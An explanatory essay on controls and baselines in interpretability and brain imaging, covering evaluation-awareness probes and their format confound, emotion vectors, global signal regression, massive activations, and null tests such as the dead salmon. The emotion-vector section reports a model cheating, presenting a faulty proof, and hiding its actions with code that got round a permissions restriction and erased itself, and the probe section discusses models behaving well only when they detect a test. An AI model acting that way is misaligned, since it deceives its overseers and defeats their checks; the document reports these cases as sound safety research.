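*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measured how much damage an imbalance of topics can do. The researchers built vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from examples of which about 90% came from one topic. The vectors built from the skewed examples had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with that topic's direction, where 1 means the same direction. The score for steering the model towards the intended concept fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction raised it to 0.583.

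Deleting a direction requires knowing what it is, so the researchers also tried a method that needs no topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than those of the other concepts. The similarity to the topic direction fell to 0.071, and the score was 0.543. The method filters out topic because the other concepts' examples vary in topic too. It would not filter out a confound that occurs only in the target concept's examples.

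### Crossing the concept with the format

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, shows why the choice of comparison matters. Safety researchers want to measure this ability because a test is useless if the model behaves well only when it detects one. They usually train a probe for it with benchmark questions as the positive examples and real users' messages as the negative ones. But benchmark questions also differ in format, often because they have a rigid layout with four lettered answers.

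A factorial design separates the two by crossing the concept with the format. An invented component might have these average activations:

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Deployment (ordinary use) | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect across both levels of the other factor, and the interaction is a difference between differences:

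main effect of concept = [(5.0 + 1.0) − (4.0 + 1.0)] ÷ 2 = 0.5

main effect of format = [(5.0 + 4.0) − (1.0 + 1.0)] ÷ 2 = 3.5

interaction = (5.0 − 4.0) − (1.0 − 1.0) = 1.0

The usual comparison, benchmark questions against casual messages, gives 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0. This difference always equals the sum of the two main effects, so here seven-eighths of the apparent response to evaluation is a response to format. The two factors also interact, because the component distinguishes evaluation from deployment only when the text looks like a benchmark. The concept effect of 0.5 is the average of 1.0 in that format and zero in the other.

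Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran this design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions came from three well-known tests, and the casual deployment prompts were the opening messages of real conversations, selected to match the benchmark questions in length. To fill the other two cells, Devbunova had a language model rewrite some of the users' messages as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test as casual evaluation prompts. A "standard" probe learned only from benchmark questions and casual messages. A "paired" probe learned from all four kinds. Each percentage is the share of prompts that the probe classified as evaluation:

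| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe is almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on. Averaged over all four kinds, its accuracy is 51%, about chance, while the paired probe's is 98%. By the formulas above, the standard probe has a main effect of 97 percentage points for format and 2 for evaluation. Layout seems to matter more than tone, because the probe classified almost none of the users' messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in formal academic prose with their structure unchanged.

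The results for the standard probe are more convincing than those for the paired one. The paired probe was tested on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little evidence of a test, so the standard probe's 0% there may be correct. Its 94.5% may be defensible too, since real users seldom write four-option questions, which makes such a question reasonable evidence of a test. Devbunova tested one model, using only linear probes, and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

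An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), appears to point the other way. It built difference-of-means probes for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The chosen probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions in the same layer, 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length, and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The researchers chose the layer by its score on these same prompts, which favours the probe a little, but the gap is wide.

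The probe is therefore measuring more than length or punctuation, but it could still be measuring layout, which neither of those simple classifiers captures well. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts it classified as tests often had more structure, and that it responded to users' mathematics questions when they resembled benchmark problems. However, they built their probes differently from Devbunova's standard one. An example pair in their paper contains the same question about being tested and differs only in whether the answer is yes or no, so format cancels by the algebra above. Running Devbunova's rewritten prompts through this probe would show whether format affects it in practice.

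Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also began with closely matched texts, 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. Used as a probe, the resulting direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark in each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, and a random-direction control did not explain the result. But chats and benchmark questions differ in format, so the test reintroduced a confound that the matched prompts had kept out of the direction. The probe's score also barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested, with correlations below 0.19. This is weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no such mention.

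### Emotions as each other's baseline

Sofroniew and colleagues used the average across emotions as the baseline for their 171 emotion vectors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve stories per emotion on each of the same 100 topics, more than 200,000 in total. The researchers averaged each emotion's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, then subtracted the baseline. Because every emotion had the same topics, the subtraction removes the effect of topic, along with anything else that all the stories share, such as narrative style or a general response to emotional text.

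The subtraction makes the 171 differences add up to zero, so each vector depends on which emotions are on the list. Adding fifty kinds of sadness would shift the average and so change the vector for "happy". The subtraction also removes only the *average* intensity. Stories about terror are presumably more intense than most, so the vector for terror still includes the extra intensity.

The researchers also removed the neutral-transcript axes mentioned earlier, which accounted for half the variance in those transcripts, and checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents. Each vector was most active on text that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also predicted the model's preferences among 64 activities. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated at 0.71 with how much the model preferred an activity, and activation of the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74.

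The "loving" vector, which rose in all twelve of the test scenarios described earlier, shows a limit of this baseline. The averages came from stories, but activity in the scenarios was measured just before the assistant replied to a user. If the model is preparing an empathetic reply at that point, subtracting the average for other stories can't remove the effect, because the stories don't include an assistant about to reply. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors probably still contain some confounds from the data.

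### Do the vectors represent emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors may reflect the model's representation of its situation, including how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters would overlap with a representation of running out of options. None of the subtractions would remove such a confound.

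The evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model. When the model failed repeatedly at a task, activation of its "desperate" vector rose, then fell once the model found a way to finish, even by cheating. In one case, the model could not prove a theorem and presented a faulty proof, and activation of its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. The argument is not very strong, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

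Experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting things without permission, provide a better argument. Adding either negative emotion vectors like "paranoia" or a vector for a perfectionist persona made the model stop and reason. Perfectionism is a character trait, not an emotion, so the two kinds of vector may share something else, perhaps a representation of situations that call for care.

Peiris suggests a test that Anthropic could easily run. The system card describes episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, for example with code that got around a permissions restriction and then erased itself. Anthropic reported SAE features for these episodes, including ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors stay flat while those features are highly active, the emotion vectors don't capture what matters for concealment. If the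 two rise and fall together, that supports the emotional interpretation. Peiris also proposes checking whether SAE features related to cheating become active before "desperate" rises, which would suggest that desperation accompanies the cheating without causing it.

Flat readings would matter in practice, because a monitor based on emotions would miss concealment. But they would not show what the vectors represent when they do respond, since people can also hide things calmly. Researchers could test this more directly with a factorial design, in which desperate characters and calm characters each appear in some stories with plenty of options and in others with none left. The existing stories cross emotion with topic but not with situation, because a model asked to write about a desperate character will usually invent desperate circumstances. The Tylenol test doesn't separate emotion from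 situation either, because a larger dose changes both.

### What each baseline removes

| Baseline | What it cancels | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rest or bland text | The resting level | Nearly everything else about the task or text |
| Matched neutral condition | Whatever the researcher matched, such as length, format or movement | Salience and effort |
| Other members of the same category | Whatever the whole category shares | Differences in intensity within the category |
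| Minimal pair | Almost all wording and format | Everything that the changed word implies |
| Equally salient control | Salience | Any attribute that nobody matched |

A stricter baseline can cancel the response that a researcher wants to study. Subtracting the average response across emotions helps distinguish fear from anger, but it would hide a component that responds equally to every emotion. Finding that component requires comparing emotional text with neutral text that is just as striking.

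Minimal pairs remove most surface cues, but they don't necessarily control for surprise. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) used them in a localizer, comparing the activations for grammatical sentences with those for corresponding ungrammatical ones. The overlap reported in the title is what one would expect of units that handle agreement in general, but units that respond to any unexpected word could also produce it, because a grammatical error is surprising. Testing grammatical sentences that are equally unexpected would help to separate the two explanations.

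Equally salient controls address this problem, but they require a measure of salience, and the toy unit in the first section showed that a modest mismatch can hide a real effect. Researchers can avoid needing an exact match by including a control that is clearly *more* salient than the condition of interest. For example, if a component responds more to a calm lie than to a true report of a gas leak, salience can't explain the difference.

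## How can a signal shared by the whole brain or network be removed?

A good baseline removes what two conditions share on average, but some shared signals change from moment to moment. For example, many people start to get drowsy within the first few minutes of a brain scan, and activity then shifts across much of the cortex at once. Researchers can estimate such a signal, subtract it and see whether a component still responds. If the response disappears, either it was nonspecific or the subtraction removed a specific response along with the shared signal.

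### How arousal moves activity across the brain

Arousal depends on small groups of cells in the brainstem and the basal forebrain, a region deep at the front of the brain. These cells send fibres across the cortex and release chemicals, such as noradrenaline, that alter how other cells respond. The pupils widen as arousal rises, even in constant light, so researchers often use pupil size to track arousal. But they can't tell from pupil size which chemical is responsible, because the noradrenaline, acetylcholine, serotonin and dopamine systems all contribute, according to *The Pupil‐Brain System at Rest*.

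Activity below the cortex offers another way to track arousal. Liu, de Zwart and colleagues (2018), in *Subcortical evidence for a contribution of arousal to fMRI studies*, analysed simultaneous fMRI scans and electrical recordings from three monkeys. They looked for peaks in the global signal, the average fMRI signal across the whole brain. At the larger peaks, the signal rose in about 91% of voxels, and the peaks followed a sequence of electrical changes that earlier research had linked to brief drops in arousal. In resting scans of 94 people, the signal rose in 94% of grey-matter voxels when the global signal was high, but fell in parts of the basal forebrain, thalamus and midbrain that promote wakefulness.

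A widespread rise in fMRI activity can therefore mean that someone is becoming less alert. Liu and colleagues did not directly measure arousal in the human volunteers, but the match with the monkey recordings makes their interpretation plausible.

A shared signal can also hide a selective response. In *Dynamic modulation of decision biases by brainstem arousal systems*, de Gee, Colizoli and colleagues (2017) asked 14 people to detect a faint striped pattern in flickering noise. The overall fMRI response did not differ in any region between trials with the pattern and trials without it. The pattern did evoke a weak response in the visual cortex, but a much larger response occurred on every trial, with or without the pattern.

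De Gee and colleagues separated the two by using the preference of most of the cells concerned for stripes at a particular angle. They correlated the activity across voxels on each trial with a template for the angle of the target. A correlation is unaffected by any rise that is the same in every voxel, so the template was sensitive to the stripes and much less so to the task as a whole. Its scores clearly distinguished trials with the pattern from trials without it.

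The stimulus-specific response was no larger on trials when people's pupils widened more. Most people were too ready to answer "no", but this bias shrank on these high-arousal trials, and choice-related activity in parietal and prefrontal areas shifted towards "yes". If arousal caused that shift, removing all its effects from the data would also remove part of the explanation for people's behaviour.

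The effects of arousal also vary between people. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Cognitive Arousal on the Contrast Response*, Pan, Vinke and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 people who watched striped patterns while judging spoken sums. Hard sums widened their pupils by an average of 0.24 mm compared with easy ones. The group's average response in the visual cortex did not differ significantly between hard and easy sums, but responses increased in some people and decreased in others. The people whose pupils widened most tended to show decreases, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.69 in the first two visual areas.

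Pan and colleagues speculate that visual responses grow as arousal rises to a moderate level and shrink beyond it. Even if they are wrong, subtracting one average arousal effect from everyone's data would leave most of the problem unsolved, so researchers need to estimate the effect separately for each person.

### Global signal regression, step by step

The simplest way to do this is global signal regression. Suppose a scan has N voxels, and yᵢ(t) is the signal of voxel i at time t, measured from that voxel's own average. The method has three steps:

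1. Average all the voxels at each moment: g(t) = [y₁(t) + … + y_N(t)] ÷ N
2. Find how strongly each voxel follows that average: βᵢ = covariance(yᵢ, g) ÷ variance(g)
3. Subtract the shared part and keep the remainder: rᵢ(t) = yᵢ(t) − βᵢg(t)

Researchers then usually correlate the remainders from different regions. They call this correlation functional connectivity, and take a high value as a sign that two regions work together.

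Removing g creates negative correlations because g is calculated from the same voxels it is used to correct. The βᵢ always average exactly 1, so the remainders add up to zero at every moment, and whenever some are above zero, others must be below it. With only two regions, the remainders would be mirror images of each other and correlate at −1, whatever the regions were doing. With three unrelated regions of equal variance, each pair of remainders would correlate at −0.5.

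Regression can also hide a real connection. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013), in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, describe a simulation of two groups of people who differ in a single connection. A smaller example with three regions of equal variance can be worked out by hand. In group A no regions are correlated, and in group B only regions 1 and 2 are:

| Regions | Group A, before → after | Group B, before → after |
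|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 → −0.50 | 0.50 → −0.14 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 → −0.50 | 0 → −0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 → −0.50 | 0 → −0.65 |

The one real connection has become a weak negative correlation. Regression has also created differences between the groups in the other two pairs. This happens because the signals from regions 1 and 2 vary together in group B, so they make up more of the average and regression removes more of them.

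In the larger simulation, regression produced significant group differences everywhere instead of in the one correct place. Gotts and colleagues also compared real scans of 31 people with autism and 29 without. Regression reversed the direction of the group differences. It also changed where the groups differed, so that these places no longer matched the places where connectivity was related to symptoms.

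### The dispute over global signal regression

Much of the dispute concerns a 2005 study that reported that activity in two large brain networks rose and fell in opposition while people rested. In 2009, Kevin Murphy and colleagues showed that global signal regression forces negative correlations to appear, and recommended against using it. Michael Fox and colleagues confirmed the mathematics but concluded that the method could still be useful. Murphy and Fox later wrote *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (2017) together.

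They agreed that regression guarantees some negative correlations but doesn't determine where they fall or whether they are consistent from person to person. Some studies have found negative correlations without regression. In awake rats, for example, activity in part of the frontal cortex was negatively correlated with activity in the amygdala, with or without regression. This relationship was absent under anaesthesia even after regression, so the arithmetic of regression alone can't explain it.

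Global signal regression also removes much unwanted variation, because breathing, heartbeat and head movement all affect the global signal. *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines for motion correction* cites an analysis in which another cleaning method left behind fluctuations caused by breathing, and only global signal regression removed them. But Murphy and Fox cite evidence that the signal is partly neural. In monkeys, electrical activity at a single site in the cortex correlated with fMRI signals across nearly the whole cortex.

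They concluded that the right choice depends on the question. They compared the problem to studying ripples on a pond on a windy day. Someone who wants to know the wind's direction should keep the movement that all the ripples share, while someone trying to find where a pebble fell may need to remove it.

Recent studies still disagree about how much neural signal global signal regression removes. In *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals*, Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2025) recorded fMRI, electrical activity at the scalp (EEG), heart rate and breathing together. The global signal correlated at about 0.6 with heart rate and breathing but only about −0.1 with EEG. Regression weakened the connectivity patterns linked to heart rate and breathing and did not significantly change those linked to EEG. But the study analysed only 11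 people, too few to rule out a modest loss, and EEG barely detects activity deep in the brain.

In *A new fMRI quality metric using multi-echo information*, Gonzalez-Castillo, Caballero-Gaudes and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion from 439 scans that measured the signal at several delays after each radio pulse. Signal changes due to blood oxygen grow with the delay and many artefacts do not, so the researchers could estimate how much each scan reflected blood oxygen. Regression improved the signal-to-noise ratio but lowered this estimate. Heart rate and breathing didn't seem to account for the drop, which suggests that neural signal was lost. Predictions of people's fluid intelligence (their ability to solve unfamiliar problems) also became less precise.

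The larger study is more persuasive because it also tested whether the cleaned data were more useful. But it offers only indirect evidence that neural signal was lost, and regression might have done better on a different prediction task.

Even a perfect subtraction removes only the signal added to each region, and arousal may also change how strongly regions influence one another. In *Physiological arousal as a predominant source of individual differences*, Hill, Zhai and colleagues (2026) estimated arousal in 462 people from slow, body-wide oscillations in the blood. Their measure correlated at 0.70 with connectivity between a network that supports inward thought and one that supports attention to the outside world. The relationship persisted after they removed the oscillations from each voxel. A connection that remains after regression may therefore still reflect how alert people were.

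Another option is to estimate alertness and include it in the analysis as a separate variable. In *fMRI-based detection of alertness predicts behavioral response variability*, Goodale, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) used EEG to find the fMRI pattern that accompanies alertness. They then scored how closely each moment of 12 other scans matched that pattern. Higher scores just before a tone predicted faster responses to it. Accounting for these scores strengthened the estimated activation in auditory and motor areas and made the widespread decreases elsewhere smaller.

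Because the pattern came from separate scans, this method doesn't force the remainders to add up to zero. It can still remove too much, since hearing a tone also makes people more alert. Goodale and colleagues acknowledge that some of the decreases they removed may have been real local responses.

### Shared signals in language models

Language models' activations contain a large component that is shared across nearly all texts. A few dimensions can take extremely large values, known as massive activations. Partly because of these, the activations for unrelated texts often point in almost the same direction.

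A dimension that is large in every activation distorts cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two activations are alike. Suppose two texts produce the activations (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 10,000. Dividing that by the product of the two lengths, 10,001, gives a cosine of about 0.9999, so the texts are practically identical by this measure. Without the first dimension, the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

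Researchers make such corrections to a copy of the activations and leave the running model unchanged. Deleting the large values from the model can seriously damage it, as Kovaleva and colleagues showed in 2021 by removing a small set of outlying dimensions.

The mildest correction is mean-centring, which subtracts the average activation over a sample of texts. It works well if the shared part is the same in every text. It has the same side effect as global signal regression, because the centred activations must add up to zero. The two activations above become (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1, so texts that were only different look like opposites. As with the emotion baseline, mean-centring also removes whatever all the texts share, so using a sample of only deceptive texts would remove the average response to deception.

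If the massive activation varies between texts, mean-centring is not enough. Suppose two deceptive texts produce (120, 1, 0) and (80, 1, 0), and two honest ones produce (120, 0, 1) and (80, 0, 1). The cosines then depend heavily on the correction:

| Correction | Two deceptive texts | A deceptive and an honest text with the same first value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean-centring | −1.00 | 1.00 |
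| Z-scoring each dimension | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Mean-centring, then removing the first dimension | 1.00 | −1.00 |

After mean-centring alone, the two deceptive texts look like opposites, and a deceptive text looks the same as an honest one. The other two corrections make the deceptive texts more similar to each other than to the honest ones.

Z-scoring subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varies equally. This helps when the size of a dimension's values is unrelated to its importance. But z-scoring also amplifies dimensions that contain only a little noise, and shrinks the large differences that a real concept produces. Because it treats each dimension separately, it can't remove a shared signal spread across many of them. For example, if alarming text slightly raises a thousand dimensions, it will still raise them after z-scoring.

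Researchers can remove a signal spread across the network by finding the directions along which activations vary most and projecting them out. However, the direction with the most variation may be the one they are studying. In a sample that is half deceptive and half honest, for example, that direction could easily represent deception.

A safer approach is to estimate the unwanted directions from data that don't contain the concept, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with neutral transcripts. Neuroscientists similarly estimate noise from white matter and the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, where they expect little neural signal. The separation is imperfect, since Goodale and colleagues found that the signal in the ventricles rose with alertness.

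### Checking the measurement with a positive control

After any of these corrections, researchers need to check whether their measurement can still detect what they are looking for. They can do this with a positive control, a case where it should be present.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows why this matters. Its evidence comes from one author's research programme on refusal and moral judgement in four open-weight models. Each failure it describes appeared in only one or two of the models, and nobody has yet tested the proposed checks in other research programmes.

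Several of the failures involve the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the data's main axes. If three axes have equal variance, the ratio is 3. If their variances are 98, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100² ÷ 9,606, or about 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis.

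Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies within the model's "moral subspace", the space spanned by three directions previously found from texts about morality. The score is the fraction of a direction's length that falls inside that space. It was measured at the last marker before the model's reply, where the decision to refuse can be read. A low score for refusal would seem to show that refusal has little to do with morality.

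The positive control was to hold out moral directions one at a time and score them in the same way. They should have scored high, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.47. In a covariance-matched null, a set of random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations, the top 5% scored above 0.557. The measurement therefore could not distinguish moral directions from random ones, so a low score for refusal would have been uninformative.

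Activations at this marker have a participation ratio of only 14.7, compared with 40 to 63 within the text of the request. Three dimensions are about a fifth of such a small space, so a random direction overlaps with them substantially. Its typical score is roughly √(3 ÷ 14.7), or 0.45, which is within the range of the positive control. Z-scoring lowered the threshold only from 0.557 to 0.52, because no single dimension caused the overlap.

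The participation ratio was low at this point in all four models, but that didn't always invalidate the measurement. In GPT-OSS-20B, the positive control still passed, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.48. A low ratio is therefore a reason to doubt the measurement, but the positive control is the better test of whether it works.

Massive activations caused a different failure in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions that match the activations' variation nearly all point towards the massive dimensions, so they resemble one another. The threshold for the cosine between two directions reached 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. Hardly any real relationship could exceed these thresholds, so a researcher might easily conclude that none existed. The threshold for scores in the moral subspace reached 0.92 in Qwen but only 0.36 in Llama.

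Z-scoring helped much more here:

| | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the largest dimension | 1.4% | 32% | 59% |
| Participation ratio before z-scoring | 43 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Participation ratio after z-scoring | 94 | 89 | 39 |

OLMo-3 has no comparable massive activation in these data, and its results led to the same conclusions before and after z-scoring. This is some evidence that z-scoring doesn't create spurious findings.

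The choice of correction can change the conclusion. For one measurement of refusal, z-scoring gave a score of 0.20 for overlap with the moral subspace, above the controls at 0.10, which suggested unusually strong overlap. Removing the dominant dimensions instead gave almost the same score, 0.21, but the controls now scored 0.45 to 0.55, which suggested unusually weak overlap.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or measuring at another position when such a disagreement appears, because no adjustment to the null can resolve it. The choice of position can matter a great deal. Llama's largest dimension accounts for 32% of the variance within the text of requests, but at the marker before the reply, z-scoring lowered the threshold only from 0.148 to 0.114.

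The overall size of activations also differs between layers, which caused an error in an earlier paper by the same author. That paper reported that late and early layers differed by a factor of 7 to 15 on a measure of fragility. After the author adjusted for the size of each layer's activations, the factor fell to about 2. The author found the mistake only when rereading the results after publication, and has no estimate of how many similar errors remain undetected.

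## What would the same analysis find where there is nothing to find?

A negative control applies the same analysis to something that can't contain the claimed response, to see whether the result is still positive.

### The dead salmon

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what each person was feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

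The threshold was p < 0.001. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. About one inactive voxel in a thousand will therefore pass by chance, or about eight in a search of this size. Smoothing the images, a routine step, also spreads each chance fluctuation over neighbouring voxels, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like real activity.

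Bennett and colleagues applied two kinds of correction to the salmon data. One controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole search. The other controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even when they relaxed the permitted rate to 25%.

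Many neuroscientists were not making these corrections. Bennett and colleagues, in a later journal article with almost the same title, found corrections in 74% of 260 fMRI studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had made the corrections. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction.

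### Searching 73,728 features

A researcher looking for a "deception feature" in an SAE runs a similar search. One SAE for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 73,728 features. Suppose that none of them has anything to do with deception, and that the researcher compares each one's activation on deceptive and honest texts. At p < 0.05, the expected number of false hits is

73,728 × 0.05 ≈ 3,686

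The researcher could then read the texts that activate the top few dozen, and would probably find some that seem to fit.

The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 ÷ 73,728 ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻⁷

The Bonferroni correction works however the features are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they are correlated, and it misses weak effects. Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient. The usual procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ 73,728, and accepts the first k features. If 500 features pass, the threshold is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times Bonferroni's, and up to 25 of the 500 are likely to be false. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*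 recommends this method when researchers will accept more false positives in return for more true ones. The method suits a first search for candidates better than a claim about one feature.

For a single feature, researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the feature with half of their texts and testing it on the other half, so that the second half involves only one test. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of how strongly the feature responds, because luck usually inflates the top score in a large search.

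None of these methods tests whether a response is specific. The toy unit in the first section would pass the Bonferroni threshold easily with fifty deceptive texts and fifty bland ones.

### Counting null results

Textbook p-values rest on assumptions about how the data vary, and SAE features, which are inactive on most texts, often violate them. Researchers can instead build the null distribution themselves. They shuffle the "deceptive" and "honest" labels at random, repeat the analysis, and do this many times. The empirical p-value is

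p = (1 + number of null results at least as extreme as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of null draws)

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real result as one of the draws, which prevents a p-value of zero. The smallest possible p-value then depends on the number of draws. With 20 draws, p can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real result beats them all. With 100 draws, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

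*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any number of draws. But 20 draws are only just enough for one claim. A researcher who tests all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 519 draws, and one who tests all 73,728 features needs at least 1,474,559.

Searching all the features takes much less computation if, after each shuffle, the researcher puts every feature's score on a common scale and records only the highest. A thousand shuffles are plenty. A feature counts as significant if its score on the unshuffled data beats 95% of these maximum scores. The maximums show how well the best feature would score if none were related to deception, so the test already allows for the size of the search and for correlations between features.

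### Which question does each null answer?

Shuffling labels is only one way to create a situation with nothing to find. The right null depends on which explanation the researcher wants to exclude:

| Null | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Is the component related to the labels at all? |
| Control task | The words and the type of probe | Could the probe have memorised the answers? |
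| Randomly weighted network | The architecture and the texts | Does the result depend on what the network learned? |
| Random dictionary | The trained network and the number of features | Did the SAE need to learn its features? |
| Random feature set | The network, the SAE and the size of the set | Do these features matter more than others? |
| Smooth surrogate map | The smoothness of a brain map | Do two maps match better than smoothness alone would make them? |

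A unit that responds to anything alarming could pass every test in the table that applies to language models.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check whether probes were reading information from a network or learning the task themselves. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label. "Cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, we could learn little about the network from the first score. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores "selectivity", but it measures a property of the probe, not whether a component responds selectively to a concept.

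A random feature set is useful when a claim concerns a group of components. *Cortical structural differences in major depressive disorder* describes a genetic test of whether a brain pattern was related to a set of genes linked to depression. Researchers randomly reassigned the labels marking those genes 5,000 times and repeated the analysis. The equivalent for an SAE is to ablate random sets with the same number of features as the claimed set, preferably features that are active as often and as strongly.

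Brain maps need a special null because neighbouring points on the cortex tend to have similar values. If the N points on two unrelated maps were independent, their correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√N. With 10,000 points, that is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.1 would be ten standard deviations from zero. If smoothness leaves only the equivalent of 50 independent points, the standard deviation is 0.14, and a correlation of 0.1 is within the range expected by chance. Shuffling individual points destroys the smoothness, which makes large chance correlations look much rarer than they are.

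The popular "spin test" preserves a brain map's smoothness by projecting the map onto a sphere, rotating it at random and projecting it back. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, applied it to pairs of simulated maps that were unrelated by construction. When they generated the maps on a sphere, the test gave false positives at the intended rate of 5%. When they generated the maps on the folded surface of the brain, the rate rose with smoothness, because the projection distorts distances. Discarding the worst 77.5% of rotations brought the rate back to 5%, but risked missing real relationships.

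*Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which the spin test and a rival method produced two to ten times too many false positives on very smooth maps. The paper's method splits a map into patterns of different wavelengths and randomly rotates each group of similar wavelengths separately.

Language models have the same problem, because nearby tokens in a text have similar activations. A hundred texts of 200 tokens each provide 20,000 activations but only a hundred independent labels. Researchers therefore need to shuffle labels between whole texts rather than between single tokens.

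### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. Several of the main axes of variation in its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

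Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is a harder case, because its success need not be a statistical accident. A random network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with good reviews.

The researchers propose comparing a trained network with randomised copies of itself instead of with guessing. They trained probes on 100 random versions of BERT and calculated an empirical p-value for each layer of the real one. For film reviews, every layer of the trained network easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers, so a larger experiment might distinguish those layers from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

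A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M, a small language model, represents where places are. The researchers kept its trained embeddings (the initial numbers assigned to each token) and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more than the random ones. This is evidence that the model learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain.

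A layer can fail such a test and still contain the information, because both networks will contain any concept that is easy to read from the words themselves. The test measures what training added, so it is suitable for supporting claims about what the model learned, but not for deciding whether a probe works.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of each feature based on the texts that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

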